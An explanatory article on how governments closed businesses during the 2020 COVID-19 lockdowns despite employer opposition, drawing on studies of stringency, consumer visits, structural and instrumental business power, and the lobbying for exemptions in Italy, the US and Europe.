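# COVID-19 lockdowns as a case of government override of business opposition

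## What governments closed in 2020

In early 2020 most of the world's governments ordered businesses to close, told people to stay at home and restricted travel to slow the spread of COVID-19, a respiratory infection new to humans that had appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019. By mid-April more than half the world's population was under official instruction to stay at home, and output in rich countries was heading for its largest quarterly fall on record. Many of the firms that had to close objected but closed anyway. The episode is therefore a test case for when a government can stop businesses that do not want to stop, and whether it could do the same to the companies that build artificial intelligence.

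### Who gave the orders, and how strict they were

Lockdowns are legal orders that close workplaces and public venues or confine people to their homes to slow an epidemic. News counts from the spring of 2020 used the word more loosely, including official advice to stay at home, which a bar owner could legally ignore, as well as orders enforced by fines. Japan had no lockdown in the legal sense because its government urged people to stay in but did not force them.

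The orders came from different levels of government. India's national government locked down the whole country. In Italy the prime minister issued national decrees, and regions including Lombardy added ordinances, some of them stricter than the national ones. In the United States governors issued the stay-at-home orders. *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, by Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, reviews the legal texts that the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories issued between 1 March and 31 May 2020. It reports mandatory orders in 42 of these jurisdictions, covering 73% of US counties. Eight more only advised people to stay at home, and six, including Arkansas and Connecticut, did neither. The study covers only stay-at-home orders, so a state in the last group could still have closed its restaurants.

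Researchers at Oxford University built the stringency index, the most widely used measure for comparing these policies. It scores from 0 to 100 how strict a government's closure and movement rules are on a given date. *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, by Hale, Angrist and colleagues, describes how about 400 volunteers read government announcements and news reports and gave each country a level on nine indicators: schools, workplaces, public events, gatherings, public transport, staying at home, movement inside the country, international travel and public information campaigns. For workplaces, the levels are 0 (no measure), 1 (the government recommends closing), 2 (some sectors must close) and 3 (everything except essential business must close). An essential business is one that a closure order exempts because the government judges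 its output necessary.

Each level then becomes a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

Here v is the level on that day and N is the highest level the indicator allows. F is 1 if the indicator distinguishes local from national rules and 0 otherwise. f is 1 if the rule covers the whole country and 0 if it covers only part. An order closing all but essential workplaces nationwide therefore scores 100, and the same order in a single region scores 100 × 2.5 / 3, or about 83. If there is no rule, the score is 0. The index is the simple average of the nine scores.

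Because the average is unweighted, closing every non-essential workplace in a country adds about 11 points to the index, the same as a full national information campaign. The index is a fair guide to how much a government restricted, but a poor guide to what the restrictions cost firms. It also leaves out enforcement and compliance. In spring 2020, French residents had to fill in a form before leaving the house and British residents did not, but both countries are coded at the same level for stay-at-home rules. Where one region had tougher rules than the rest, the coders recorded the tougher rule, so the national scores of the United States and Brazil are biased upward.

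### From Wuhan to India, January to March

Chinese authorities sealed off Wuhan on 23 January 2020 and other cities in Hubei province soon afterwards. The World Health Organization called the quarantine of a city that size new to science. For the next six weeks, few governments elsewhere went nearly as far. Italy closed off eleven northern towns in late February, and on 9 March Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte announced the first national lockdown, which restricted movement across the country from the following day. Over the next two weeks, decrees shut bars, restaurants and most shops, and then, despite resistance from employers, non-essential factories.

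Most other rich countries followed within two weeks of Conte's announcement. Spain's government confined its population from 14 March and France's from 17 March. Using a related index that also covers health policies such as testing and contact tracing, Hale and colleagues found that nearly all of 183 countries reached a score of 50 within about the same two weeks in mid-March, even though their epidemics were at very different stages. Most of these countries tightened suddenly before their tenth recorded death. Hale and colleagues suggest that governments may have been copying one another.

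Britain went from partial restrictions to a mandatory lockdown in a week. The restrictions introduced on 16 March stopped short of an order to stay at home, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*. On 20 March, Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pubs, restaurants, gyms and cinemas to close that night. On 23 March, the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland imposed the lockdown, according to the Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*. The lockdown also closed non-essential shops.

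Puerto Rico issued the first American stay-at-home order on 15 March. California followed on 19 March, and other states did the same over the following weeks. On 24 March India's government ordered 1.3 billion people to stay at home, the largest lockdown of the pandemic.

### How much stopped

The news agency AFP counted the people whose governments had told them to stay at home. Its count was 500 million on 18 March, one billion on 23 March and three billion on 25 March, with India accounting for well over half of the last increase. VOA's *Half of Humanity in Virus Confinement* reported that the count was 3.9 billion on 2 April, half the world's population. Medical Xpress' *Coronavirus* (2020) reported that it had passed 4.5 billion people in 110 countries and territories by 17 April.

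That last figure combines orders with requests. About 2.93 billion people, in 66 countries and territories, were ordered to stay home. Another billion or so were only urged to, and some 500 million lived under evening and night curfews. The figure also doesn't measure business closures. AFP listed Germany among the countries that only urged people to stay home, although German authorities had ordered restaurants and many shops to close.

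The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, has the best global figures on workplace closures. In early April, the ILO (2020) estimated that 81% of the world's workforce lived in countries where the government required or recommended some workplace closures. At the peak in April, 41% of workers lived in countries that had closed all but essential workplaces across the whole economy (ILO, 2021), which is a better measure of strict closures. Both figures count all workers in the countries concerned, including supermarket cashiers and nurses who may have worked throughout, so neither is the share of workplaces that shut.

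Hours worked are a closer measure of what stopped. In the second quarter of 2020, they were 18.2% lower worldwide than at the end of 2019, a loss equivalent to 525 million full-time jobs at 48 hours a week. On 7 April the agency had forecast a fall of only 6.7%. Hours fell 29% in lower-middle-income countries, including India, and 15.8% in high-income countries.

Output fell on a similar scale. In the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, gross domestic product fell 9.8% in the second quarter compared with the first, according to provisional figures in Scoop's *Unprecedented Fall In OECD GDP By 9.8% In Q2 2020*. In the worst quarter of the 2009 financial crisis, it fell 2.3%. Early estimates in Scoop's *Unprecedented Falls In GDP In Most G20 Economies* show falls ranging from 25.2% in India to 3.2% in South Korea, with 20.4% in the United Kingdom and 9.1% in the United States. China's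 GDP grew 11.5%, because its epidemic and slump had come a quarter earlier.

Japan compelled nobody to stay at home, but its output still fell by 7.9% in the second quarter of 2020, partly because it lost trade with countries that had closed and partly because people chose to avoid shops and restaurants. Pain and Rawdanowicz (2020), in *Explaining cross-country differences in growth performance in the second quarter of 2020*, tried to separate the influence of government rules from that of fewer visits to shops, restaurants and places of entertainment across 49 economies. They measured the rules with the stringency index and the visits with Google's phone-location data. Ten extra points of stringency went with about 1 percentage point less GDP growth in the quarter when visits were held constant, and a ten-point drop in visits went with about 1.7 points less growth when stringency was held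 constant. Together the measures account for roughly 60% of the differences in growth between countries.

The split is less clear than it looks, because the figure for visits reflects both fear of the virus and the orders that closed restaurants. Using American phone data, Moreland and colleagues found that in the two weeks after California's order, movement also fell significantly in counties with no state order in force, though school closures, cancelled sport and news of deaths came in the same fortnight. The orders probably caused a substantial part of the loss, but nobody can put an exact share on it. The distinction mattered somewhat to restaurant owners, since lifting the orders would not have brought back all of their customers.

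### Four kinds of measure

"Lockdown" covers four measures that a government can impose separately, and each affects different people. The Oxford index has separate indicators for stay-at-home orders and international travel restrictions, but it groups the closing of pubs and steelworks under one indicator, workplace closing. This is a serious gap for studying the politics of business opposition.

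Venue closures shut the places that customers visit in person, such as restaurants, bars, cinemas, gyms and most shops. The ILO counts 144 million workers worldwide in accommodation and food services and 482 million in wholesale and retail, sectors that pay less than average. The natural opponents of a closure are the owners, many of whom run small businesses, and their trade associations. Owners start losing money the same evening, and a restaurant that serves no meals in March doesn't get those sales back in June.

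Some governments never closed factories. England's orders of March 2020 let manufacturers keep operating, while Italy closed non-essential ones. The opponents of factory closures are industrial employers, who tend to be larger and better organised, and can point to customers abroad and suppliers who depend on them. Manufacturing employs 463 million people, and it suffered in 2020 even where factories could stay open, because shops cancelled orders and parts did not arrive.

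Stay-at-home orders applied to individuals, and much of the resistance came from individuals. Protesters in many countries argued that the orders violated civil liberties or constitutional rights. The orders affected businesses indirectly, by keeping customers and staff away, and the extent of the effect depended on the wording. Most places still allowed people to leave home for work, but Argentina's decree of 19 March required people to stay away from their workplaces, which shut firms as surely as a direct closure order.

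Governments usually closed borders early. Hale and colleagues found that a country had a better than even chance of controlling international travel within 20 days of its first response of any kind. The restrictions hurt airlines, hotels and tour operators, as well as foreign visitors, who have no vote. UNWTO's *1 Billion Fewer International Arrivals Makes 2020 Worst Year in Tourism History* reports that international arrivals fell by a billion, or 74%, in 2020, compared with a 4% fall in 2009. The UN tourism body attributed the drop to both the restrictions and a collapse in demand, and estimated that 100 to 120 million tourism jobs were at risk.

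A claim that "business" opposed the lockdowns needs to specify which businesses and which measure. An online retailer had little reason to fight the closure of high-street shops. The ILO reported in January 2021 that employment in information and communication and in finance had grown in 2020, while hotels, restaurants and shops had lost jobs.

### The usual explanation

Governments were able to impose these closures, according to the usual explanation, because of four conditions. People could see the deaths in hospital wards in Wuhan and then in Lombardy, which gave governments a reason that few firms cared to dispute in public. The legal powers already existed, so ministers and governors could act in days. The state paid much of the cost through wage subsidies, grants and loans, which reduced what a closed firm stood to lose. Governments also promised that the closures would be temporary,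 so firms could wait them out rather than fight them.

This causal claim could mean that each of the four conditions made closure easier, or, more strongly, that closure needed all four and a government lacking any one of them would have backed down or never tried. Only the stronger version would let anyone predict what happens in another emergency where, for example, nobody has died yet.

The chronology complicates a simple version of this explanation. Most governments tightened restrictions before their own country's tenth death, so they must often have been responding to deaths elsewhere. Hale and colleagues found that economic support tended to arrive later than the closures, so many firms could at most have expected help when they closed. Because so many countries closed in the same fortnight, with several of the four conditions present at once, evidence from March 2020 alone cannot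 show which conditions mattered. Answering that requires evidence from countries and industries where one of the four was missing.

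## What counts as overriding business

A government overrides business when it imposes a cost that firms oppose and would not otherwise have borne. Many businesses that closed in March 2020 don't fit this definition. Some had already lost their customers, some wanted a closure order, and some received enough public money to make closing acceptable.

Lost customers are the easiest of these to put into figures. Suppose a bar normally takes $10,000 a week, fear of infection cuts that to $4,000, and an order then closes it. The order costs the bar $4,000 a week in takings, not $10,000. If the state pays the owner $1,500 a week, the imposed cost falls to $2,500. If the owner would have accepted that money to close without an order, the state has bought the closure rather than overridden the owner. Governments did pay firms and workers in 2020, so some closures that looked compulsory may in effect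 have been bought.

Owners who wanted an order are harder to identify. A hairdresser who fears for her staff may not be able to afford to close while the salon across the road stays open, so she may want an order that closes both. A supermarket may welcome the closure of restaurants because it gains their customers. Public complaints are weak evidence of opposition, since an owner who wants compensation has a reason to complain even about an order she privately welcomes.

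### How much of the loss the orders caused

In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (2020), the economists Goolsbee and Syverson estimated what American shops, restaurants and other customer-facing businesses would have lost without stay-at-home orders. They used location data from about 45 million mobile phones to count customer visits to 2.25 million business locations in 110 industries between 1 March and 16 May 2020. Visits fell by about 60% between the start of March and the week of 12 April.

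The same business received about half as many visits when an order was in force, but the outbreak that led governors to issue orders also frightened customers, so this drop doesn't show the effect of the orders alone. To separate the two effects, Goolsbee and Syverson compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area that shares a local economy, but on different sides of a state or county line. In the Quad Cities, for example, the Illinois towns of Moline and Rock Island had an order, while neighbouring Davenport and Bettendorf in Iowa never did. Customers on both sides faced much the same risk in the same week, so a difference in visits should reflect the order.

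The difference was about 7%. Goolsbee and Syverson conclude that legal restrictions explain only 7 of the 60 percentage points, and *Fear, lockdown, and diversion* (2021), the version in the *Journal of Public Economics*, gives the same figures. Even this may overstate the loss, because they measured visits in logarithms, which makes the 7% a share of the visits that would otherwise have happened. Of every 100 visits at the start of March, roughly 44 would have remained in mid-April without an order and 41 with one.

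The result held up in several checks. It was almost the same whether the neighbouring area never had an order (6.8%) or had one at a different time (8%). Visits fell about 8% when governments imposed orders and rose about 5% when they lifted them. Customers did not travel further once an order began, so few can have been crossing the boundary to shop. Other patterns suggest that people stayed away out of fear. Visits began to collapse before most orders took effect, fell further where more people had died, and dropped by over 70% at the busiest locations but only about 45% at the quietest.

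*Pandemic, Shutdown and Consumer Spending* (Andersen, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar comparison between Denmark and Sweden, using the bank records of about 860,000 people up to 5 April 2020. The Danish government had closed shopping malls, hairdressers and nightclubs and stopped restaurants from seating customers. Sweden limited gatherings and allowed only table service in bars and restaurants, but let most private businesses operate. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and 29% in Denmark, which suggests that the shutdown caused roughly a seventh of the Danish fall. The shutdown reduced spending by people under 30 and increased spending by people over 70, probably because lower infection rates made shopping safer for them.

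Both studies suggest that governments imposed much less on customer-facing businesses than the size of the slump implies. But the 7% is an average across all businesses in the sample, including those allowed to open. Goolsbee and Syverson estimate that restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30%, and their coefficients imply that orders restricting non-essential businesses cut visits to those businesses by about a third. The owner of a closed clothes shop therefore lost much more to the law than the 7% average suggests.

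Comparing neighbours also misses anything that affects both sides of the border. If people in Iowa stayed at home partly because the order in Illinois alarmed them, the method counts their decision as voluntary. It does the same with the effects of school closures and restaurant restrictions that applied on both sides. Andersen and colleagues avoid some of this by comparing whole countries, but Swedes could also see what the Danish government was doing and may have responded to it.

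The biggest gap is manufacturing. Goolsbee and Syverson left out factories because customer visits don't measure factory output. A car plant doesn't need shoppers to visit, so one with enough staff, parts and orders could have kept running through March. A closure order might account for nearly all of such a plant's loss. Factories short of parts or orders would have lost output anyway, and neither study can show how many factories were in each position.

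Other estimates leave room for a larger effect. Pain and Rawdanowicz found that stricter rules went with slower growth even at the same level of visits, as would be expected if some rules also stopped factories. Gupta and colleagues attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state policies. Goolsbee and Syverson object that Gupta and colleagues could not rule out that the fall began before the policies did. The two estimates also measure different things, because employment includes factories and offices as well as shops.

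### Which firms lost and which gained

Losses varied widely between industries. The table shows the average change in customer visits between January and the week of 12 April 2020, in approximate percentages converted from Goolsbee and Syverson's figures.

| Type of business | Change in visits |
|---|---|
| Cinemas | −91% |
| Bars | −85% |
| Family clothing shops | −85% |
| Gyms | −83% |
| Pharmacies | −51% |
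| Supermarkets | −47% |
| Hardware shops | −45% |
| Garden and farm suppliers | +3% |
| Outdoor power equipment shops | +19% |

Visit counts don't measure sales. If a family goes to the supermarket half as often but buys twice as much each time, the data show a 50% fall in visits, so supermarkets could gain business even as visits dropped.

The orders helped some businesses by sending them customers from other types of business. Restaurant and bar restrictions raised visits to grocers and other food sellers by 27%, according to Goolsbee and Syverson. They also write that essential businesses gained about as much from closure orders as non-essential ones lost, but their coefficients add up to a gain of only about 10%.

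Online retailers and digital services gained in the same way, by taking over purchases and meetings that could no longer happen in person. Hotels, airlines, tour operators and many manufacturers suffered huge losses. In *Business, as usual?*, Tassinari, Panarello and colleagues (2024) expect opposition to closures to be strongest in manufacturing, retail and hospitality, where few people can work remotely, and weakest in banking, finance and information technology.

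Within each industry, the busiest fifth of locations also lost a larger share of their visits than the rest, though complaints about small shops might suggest the opposite. But a quiet branch of a national chain counts as small in these figures, and a family firm with little cash may fail after a smaller drop than a chain could survive.

Business therefore had no common interest in fighting the closures. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that governments can play divided firms off against one another. After the 2008 financial crisis, once Britain's coalition government made clear that it would impose structural reforms on large banks, each bank focused on its own problems instead of their shared interests. The 2020 closure orders similarly tempted firms to act alone, because a firm could hope to be classed as essential without defeating the order. A successful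 application helped that firm and left its competitors with one fewer ally against the order.

### Why governments usually listen to business

Structural power is the influence business has, whether or not it lobbies, because governments depend on its investment and jobs. The idea owes much to the American political scientist Charles Lindblom. According to Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business*, Lindblom argued in 1977 that company managers make decisions of great public importance, such as where to build and what technology to use, without any democratic control. Governments can't ignore the jobs and growth that follow. Blokland's example is the German state of Brandenburg, where a new Tesla factory required the authorities to change zoning plans, build access roads and move a railway station.

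Lindblom's later article "The Market as Prison" explains why businesses don't need to threaten governments. Governments can forbid many things, but they cannot compel people to invest or hire, so they have to offer inducements. Reforms that hurt business automatically bring unemployment or a sluggish economy, and politicians who foresee this drop the reforms. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, gives the example of doubling the minimum wage overnight, which might attract some voters but no political party would do.

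In spring 2020, most governments acted quickly and closed many businesses, although some spared factories. If structural power had worked normally, they would have acted late and spared the industries with the most jobs and output.

Two things probably weakened the usual mechanism. First, the economic harm that would normally deter a government from closing businesses was happening anyway. A governor who refused to close restaurants could not have kept most of their customers. Ministers did not have Goolsbee and Syverson's estimates in March, but trade was already collapsing before most of the American orders. Second, firms could not escape closure by relocating. Farrelly points out that business in an open economy can move to another country, but in March 2020 most other countries were closing too, and local businesses such as pubs can't move abroad.

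*Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015) notes that, well before the pandemic, scholars struggled to reconcile the state's supposed dependence on business with how often business loses political battles. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) argues that the dependence is mutual. Large American banks need the American market, which the government regulates, as much as the government needs the banks. This account is more realistic than one-sided dependence, but it predicts less, because it fits either outcome unless one can say beforehand which side needs the other more.

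Instrumental power is the influence business gains by acting politically, through lobbying, donations or public campaigns. It depends on effort and organisation, so an employers' federation with permanent staff should get more from a government than thousands of separate bar owners. It also takes time to use, and governments issued the first orders within days, so it should have had more influence on exemptions and reopening dates than on the decision to close. Tassinari and colleagues found looser rules in Italian regions where employers' organisations applied more public pressure.

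### What changes when the public is watching

Business influence also varies with public attention. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, sums up his research as "business power goes down as political salience goes up," where salience is how much the public cares about an issue. He studied the rules on who controls companies, including takeovers, in Europe and Japan. Business does best in what he calls quiet politics, the bargaining over issues that few voters follow.

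Voters have limited attention and influence a government only when it thinks they are watching. On obscure questions, ministers often defer to expert committees, and many committee members are managers or people appointed by firms. Journalists can disrupt this arrangement by covering the issue.

Few issues have had more public attention than the closures of March 2020, so the theory of quiet politics predicts that business would lose the argument over whether to close. It also predicts that business would do better on details most people did not follow, such as the definition of an essential supplier or the conditions attached to a loan, and would regain influence as the public lost interest.

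This prediction also requires that most voters oppose what business wants, because public attention does not automatically turn them against it. Culpepper describes a Swiss vote on an inheritance tax in which business associations won in full public view by arguing that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Public attention hurt the pubs in March 2020 because most people wanted strict measures. Joppke (2026), a critic of lockdown, accepts in *Neoliberalism and the COVID-19 Pandemic* that a large majority of the population supported it, in Germany and elsewhere. The British government at first held back because it feared that the public would not accept a lockdown, a judgement that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, later called completely wrong.

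Public attention can rise very quickly after a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm such as a plane crash or an oil spill that moves an issue to the top of the political agenda. Before the event, safety rules are a matter for regulators and the industry. For some weeks afterwards, they are front-page news, and a minister who sides with the industry has to explain why in public.

The pandemic is a less clear example because its harm grew over weeks, and most governments responded to deaths in other countries. A focusing event also explains only why an issue gets attention, not what a government does about it. Swedish ministers saw the same reports from Lombardy as Danish ministers but chose much milder rules. Andersen and colleagues suggest that one reason may have been the Swedish constitution, which does not allow the government to declare a state of emergency in peacetime.

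The pandemic is also a difficult test of these theories because the news that made voters demand action made customers stay at home. A restaurant owner who put up little resistance may have lost a political fight, as Culpepper's theory predicts, or may have had too few customers to make resisting worthwhile. Both probably happened, and evidence from restaurants can't easily separate them. Factories are a better test because many still had goods to sell and employers who wanted to keep making them.

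### Where shareholders count for more, closures came later

If business influence mattered in 2020, it should have affected how quickly governments acted. Across 125 countries, governments imposed mandatory measures later where corporate governance favoured shareholders over employees and the wider community. The comparison counts the days from a country's first confirmed case to its first compulsory closure of workplaces, schools or public transport, or its first restriction on movement. The average was 11 days.

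An index of shareholder orientation combines five indicators from the World Economic Forum's 2019 competitiveness report: reliance on professional managers, shareholder-oriented governance, protection of property rights, flexibility in setting wages and weak workers' rights. A country one standard deviation higher on the index took about 28% longer to act (a coefficient of 0.25, p = 0.007), or roughly three extra days for an average country.

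The relationship was stronger under right-wing governments. An increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with about 2.5 extra days where the government was well to the right. Where it was well to the left, the estimate was 0.6 days and not statistically significant. The relationship was also stronger when an election was near. Governments may have delayed because they expected voters in shareholder-minded countries to resent a closure.

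That explanation is plausible, but the index may partly be measuring confidence in hospitals and health officials. Countries with professional managers and secure property rights tend to be rich and well governed, and the statistical model controls for economic growth and emerging-market status but not for income or the quality of government. Toshkov and colleagues, whose work Tassinari and colleagues review, found that countries with more capable governments were slower to restrict movement, perhaps because they had other ways to handle an epidemic.

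The outcome, the time until a country's first compulsory measure, is also a loose measure of override, because closing schools counted even if every factory and restaurant stayed open. The sample includes only countries that imposed at least one compulsory measure, so it cannot show whether business influence ever prevented a government from closing anything. At most, deference to shareholders delayed the first measure by a few days. That is a much weaker effect than a veto, though a few days can matter a great deal in a fast-growing epidemic.

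### Whether lockdown was a defeat for market-minded government

In 2020 some commentators saw the closures as governments reasserting themselves after decades of deferring to markets. The political theorist Shlomo Avineri wrote on 30 March that the coronavirus had killed neoliberalism, because everyone now looked to the state. In July Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times* saw a return to the idea of citizenship, in which a democratic state's first concern is the welfare of all its citizens.

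Joppke, a political sociologist, argues the opposite. He defines neoliberalism broadly, as the subordination of the state and all of social life to the market, and sees several of its features in the lockdowns: authoritarian rule, deference to experts who claim to have the one correct solution, some global governance through the World Health Organization, and an exaggerated concern with physical security. He argues that governments that could no longer offer their citizens economic security offered to protect their lives instead, and that they repeated Margaret Thatcher's claim that there was no alternative when they dismissed critics of lockdown.

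Besides neoliberalism, he lists the precautionary principle, China's apparent success, the World Health Organization's endorsement, alarming forecasts and imitation between governments as causes of lockdowns. He does not claim that neoliberalism was the most immediate cause. He concedes that tracing lockdowns to neoliberalism is counterintuitive, since their stated aim was to put lives before the economy.

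Joppke's argument is strongest as a correction to Avineri. A state that gives orders in an emergency has not necessarily changed its view of markets, and governments can expand their powers for reasons that have nothing to do with restraining business. The argument is also easier to make for vaccines, where governments carried much of the risk and private companies kept the rewards.

Joppke's account is less convincing as an explanation of the closures themselves. He defines a neoliberal state as one that subordinates itself to the market, yet these governments shut markets down. The habits he lists are not unique to neoliberal states either, and he credits China, a communist one-party state, with the first lockdown. If market-minded habits had made governments readier to lock down, shareholder-oriented countries would probably have acted sooner, but they acted later. This is only a rough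 test, because the index measures how countries govern companies rather than everything Joppke means by neoliberalism.

Sweden also complicates Joppke's argument. It avoided a general lockdown and relied on voluntary action and individual responsibility, an approach he himself describes as a neoliberal trope. The claim that governments could no longer offer economic security is hard to reconcile with the wage support that many introduced in the same weeks.

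Joppke says little about firms, but his account suggests that some of them lost badly. The German protests against lockdown drew support from small business owners, whom the closure of shops and personal services had hit especially hard. These owners could not rely on the mainstream conservative parties, which backed the restrictions along with the left. The far-right Alternative für Deutschland took up the opposition to lockdown instead, and one of its leaders later said that this had won the party lasting support among middle-class voters it had never been able to reach.

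## Industries that won exemptions and industries that did not

Once a government had decided to close businesses, most firms could no longer hope to stop it, but they could still seek exemptions. An exempt firm kept trading, and ministers kept a lockdown that looked complete to most voters, few of whom would check whether it covered products such as vinyl siding. Culpepper's theory predicts that business will do well on details of this kind.

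Governments granted exemptions in several forms. Italy and the American states listed industries that could stay open, and Italian officials also let individual firms apply for permission. Britain quarantined travellers but later excused people arriving from certain countries. Delays also helped businesses, since a factory that closed two weeks after the shops could keep producing in the meantime.

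### Italian factories

Italy found its first homegrown case of COVID-19 on 21 February 2020 in Lodi, a province in the northern region of Lombardy. Within hours the authorities closed schools and non-essential businesses in part of the province. They did not do the same for Alzano Lombardo and Nembro, two towns near Bergamo that recorded their first cases on 23 February. National health officials recommended sealing off both towns on 3 March, according to Michigan Public (2020), but the government waited until 8 March, when it locked down all of Lombardy.

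Meanwhile, local employers were trying to keep their customers calm. On 28 February, when the province of Bergamo had more than 100 known cases, the provincial branch of Confindustria, Italy's main federation of industrial employers, launched an English-language social media campaign with the hashtag #Bergamoisrunning. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by Global News, the campaign was meant to reassure nervous investors. The branch told them that the outbreak was no worse than elsewhere and that the province's steel mills were producing as normal. Several experts blame the delay in closing the two towns for the spread of the virus to the city of Bergamo, which recorded nearly six times its usual number of deaths that March.

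How far employers caused the delay is harder to establish. Unions and some of Lombardy's mayors say that Confindustria put enormous pressure on the authorities not to shut production, but the unions were its opponents in the dispute. Officials also had other reasons to hesitate. PBS's *Many failures combined to unleash death on Italy's Lombardy* (2020), another version of the same investigation, notes that Italy was the first Western country to be hit, when the World Health Organization still considered the virus containable.

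The Lombardy lockdown and the national lockdown that followed two days later both left factories open. Workers who feared for their health went on strike. Tassinari and colleagues note that Italy's stringency score had by then reached 82 out of 100, although a large share of employees were still going to work. The three main union confederations then threatened a general strike. After heated negotiations with unions and employers, the government closed non-essential production from 24 March. The worsening epidemic was also pushing ministers towards closure, but the strike threat weakened the usual case for sparing industry, because factories allowed to stay open could not have kept running if their workers walked out.

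Even then, a firm in a closed sector could ask the local prefect, the national government's representative in the province, for permission to stay open. Tassinari and colleagues recount that the local branch of Confindustria asked one northern prefecture to exempt a number of firms. The officials did not know enough about the local economy to judge the request, so they asked Confindustria for advice. Officials applying any list of essential businesses face the same difficulty, because a trade association usually knows better than they do whether a valve maker supplies hospitals or swimming pools.

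The closure still cut production sharply. Italian industrial output in April was 44.3% lower than a year earlier and 24.2% lower than in March, according to Confindustria figures reported by the news agency ANSA (2020). The decree did not cause all of that fall. Industry continued to produce more than half of its normal output during the strictest month of the lockdown.

### Did employer pressure loosen the rules?

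Tassinari and colleagues tested whether pressure from employers worked. They scored the rules in 21 Italian regions and autonomous provinces weekly for 20 weeks between February and June 2020. Their index adds up 18 indicators and, unlike the Oxford index, scores shops, professional offices, industry and agriculture separately. One indicator records where a region departed from the national rules, and gives more weight to sectors that employ more people.

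To measure pressure, Tassinari and colleagues collected 28,331 tweets about COVID-19 from the regional branches of employers' organisations and trade unions, and sorted them into positive, negative and neutral using word lists. They defined employer pressure in a given week as the number of negative COVID-19 tweets from employers' organisations divided by all the tweets those organisations posted. They then compared this share with the strictness of the region's rules two weeks later, controlling for deaths, people's movements, the local economy and regional politics.

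The coefficient for employer pressure is about −7.8. This is the change in the index if employers went from posting no negative COVID-19 tweets to posting nothing else, which never happened. The realistic effects are much smaller:

- at the average share of 0.04: 7.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.3 points looser
- at the highest share in the data, 0.265: 7.8 × 0.265 ≈ 2.1 points looser

The index peaked at about 47, so even the most intense campaign went with rules only about 4% looser than the maximum.

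However, two points is a substantial part of what the regions controlled. National decrees set most of the rules, and at the height of the lockdown only about six points separated the strictest region from the loosest. Employers who complained loudly may therefore have noticeably influenced local exceptions. Because the study measures leniency within a national lockdown, it cannot show whether employers delayed or weakened the national closure.

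Measuring lobbying through tweets may also miss the most effective pressure, because the head of an employers' federation who can telephone the regional president has little need to tweet. A negative tweet might be a complaint about late wage subsidies rather than closures, although the researchers checked a sample by hand. The relationship was weaker when they used the number of negative tweets instead of the share.

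They also expected looser rules in regions where manufacturing made up more of the economy, which would have been a sign of structural power. They found no significant effect, perhaps because the most industrial regions, such as Lombardy and Veneto, were also among the earliest and hardest hit. This result is weak evidence against structural power because, with only 21 regions, the estimate is imprecise. The data are consistent with the most industrial region having rules about nine points looser than the least industrial one, or several points stricter.

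Union pressure was associated with slightly stricter regional rules, but the association was only borderline significant. Unions probably had more influence by threatening a general strike over a national decision that the study does not cover.

### Getting on the American lists

In March 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security published an advisory list of essential workers, which governors and mayors could copy, add to or ignore. *What makes a business essential?* (Natter, 2020) reports an estimate that the list covered as many as 62 million workers, equal to about two-fifths of US non-farm payroll employment. California adopted the whole list and added its wine industry. Golf courses were open in Virginia and closed in Maryland, and bicycle shops were essential in New York but not in Ohio.

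Industries left out of the first version hired lobbyists and wrote letters. The table shows how five of them had fared by mid-April, according to Natter.

| Industry | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coal mining | Wrote that coal power was critical to hospitals | Added to the federal list |
| Laundromats | An equipment company hired a well-connected lobbying firm | Added to the federal list |
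| Guns and ammunition | Lobbied the federal government and sued states and cities | Added to the federal list, but New York kept gun shops closed |
| Beer, wine and spirits | Trade groups sought a national designation | Not on the federal list, but some states let liquor stores open |
| Vaping shops | Planned a lobbying campaign | Not on the federal list |

The sequence suggests that lobbying helped but doesn't prove it. Hospitals need electricity and people need clean clothes, so officials might have corrected those omissions without lobbying. Dan Auble of the Center for Responsive Politics, which tracks money in American politics, told Natter that getting on the list took the right contacts and the right argument. Gun sellers could also argue that closing them violated a constitutional right. New Jersey's governor lifted a temporary ban on gun sales after the National Rifle Association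 sued.

Crosson and Parinandi (2021), in *Essential or Expedient?*, used the variation between states to test whether governors favoured industries that had given money to their campaigns. They sorted the states' essential-business declarations into 99 industries and recorded which had donated to each of the 50 governors' most recent campaigns. A donation from Walmart, for example, counted as support from general merchandise stores. The resulting dataset had 4,950 pairs of a governor and an industry.

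In Good Authority, a politics site, Crosson and Parinandi report that governors designated donor industries as essential at a 10% higher rate than similar industries that had not donated. If that is a relative difference, and half of the non-donors were designated essential, about 55% of the donors would have been. The researchers allowed for factors such as the governor's party, Donald Trump's share of the state's vote in 2016 and the number of COVID-19 cases.

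Donations seemed to matter only for industries that the federal recommendations did not cover. Crosson and Parinandi suggest that governors who followed national guidance could expect less blame from the industries they closed, and so had less reason to think about donors. If a governor closed an industry that the guidance did not cover, the industry knew the governor was to blame.

They call the evidence preliminary and do not claim that anyone bought an exemption. An industry that employs many people in a state is more likely both to donate and to look essential. It may also donate to a governor who already values it. Even so, one would expect this pattern if governors had the most freedom to do favours where nobody had settled what the public needed.

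### What European lobbyists got

European surveys give a wider but less precise picture. For *Viral Lobbying* (2022), Crepaz, Junk and colleagues sent questionnaires to almost 6,000 interest groups in Austria, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and at EU level, in the summer of 2020 and again a year later. About 1,500 groups completed at least one questionnaire, and the response rates in the two rounds were 22.7% and 14.3%.

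A 2021 survey asked organisations how far COVID-19 policies had matched what they wanted, on a scale from 0 to 10. After adjustment for other differences, business groups and firms scored 5.1, and charities, campaign groups and other citizens' organisations scored 4.4. The number of lobbying staff made a bigger difference. Organisations with at least five scored 5.8, while those with the fewest scored 4.3.

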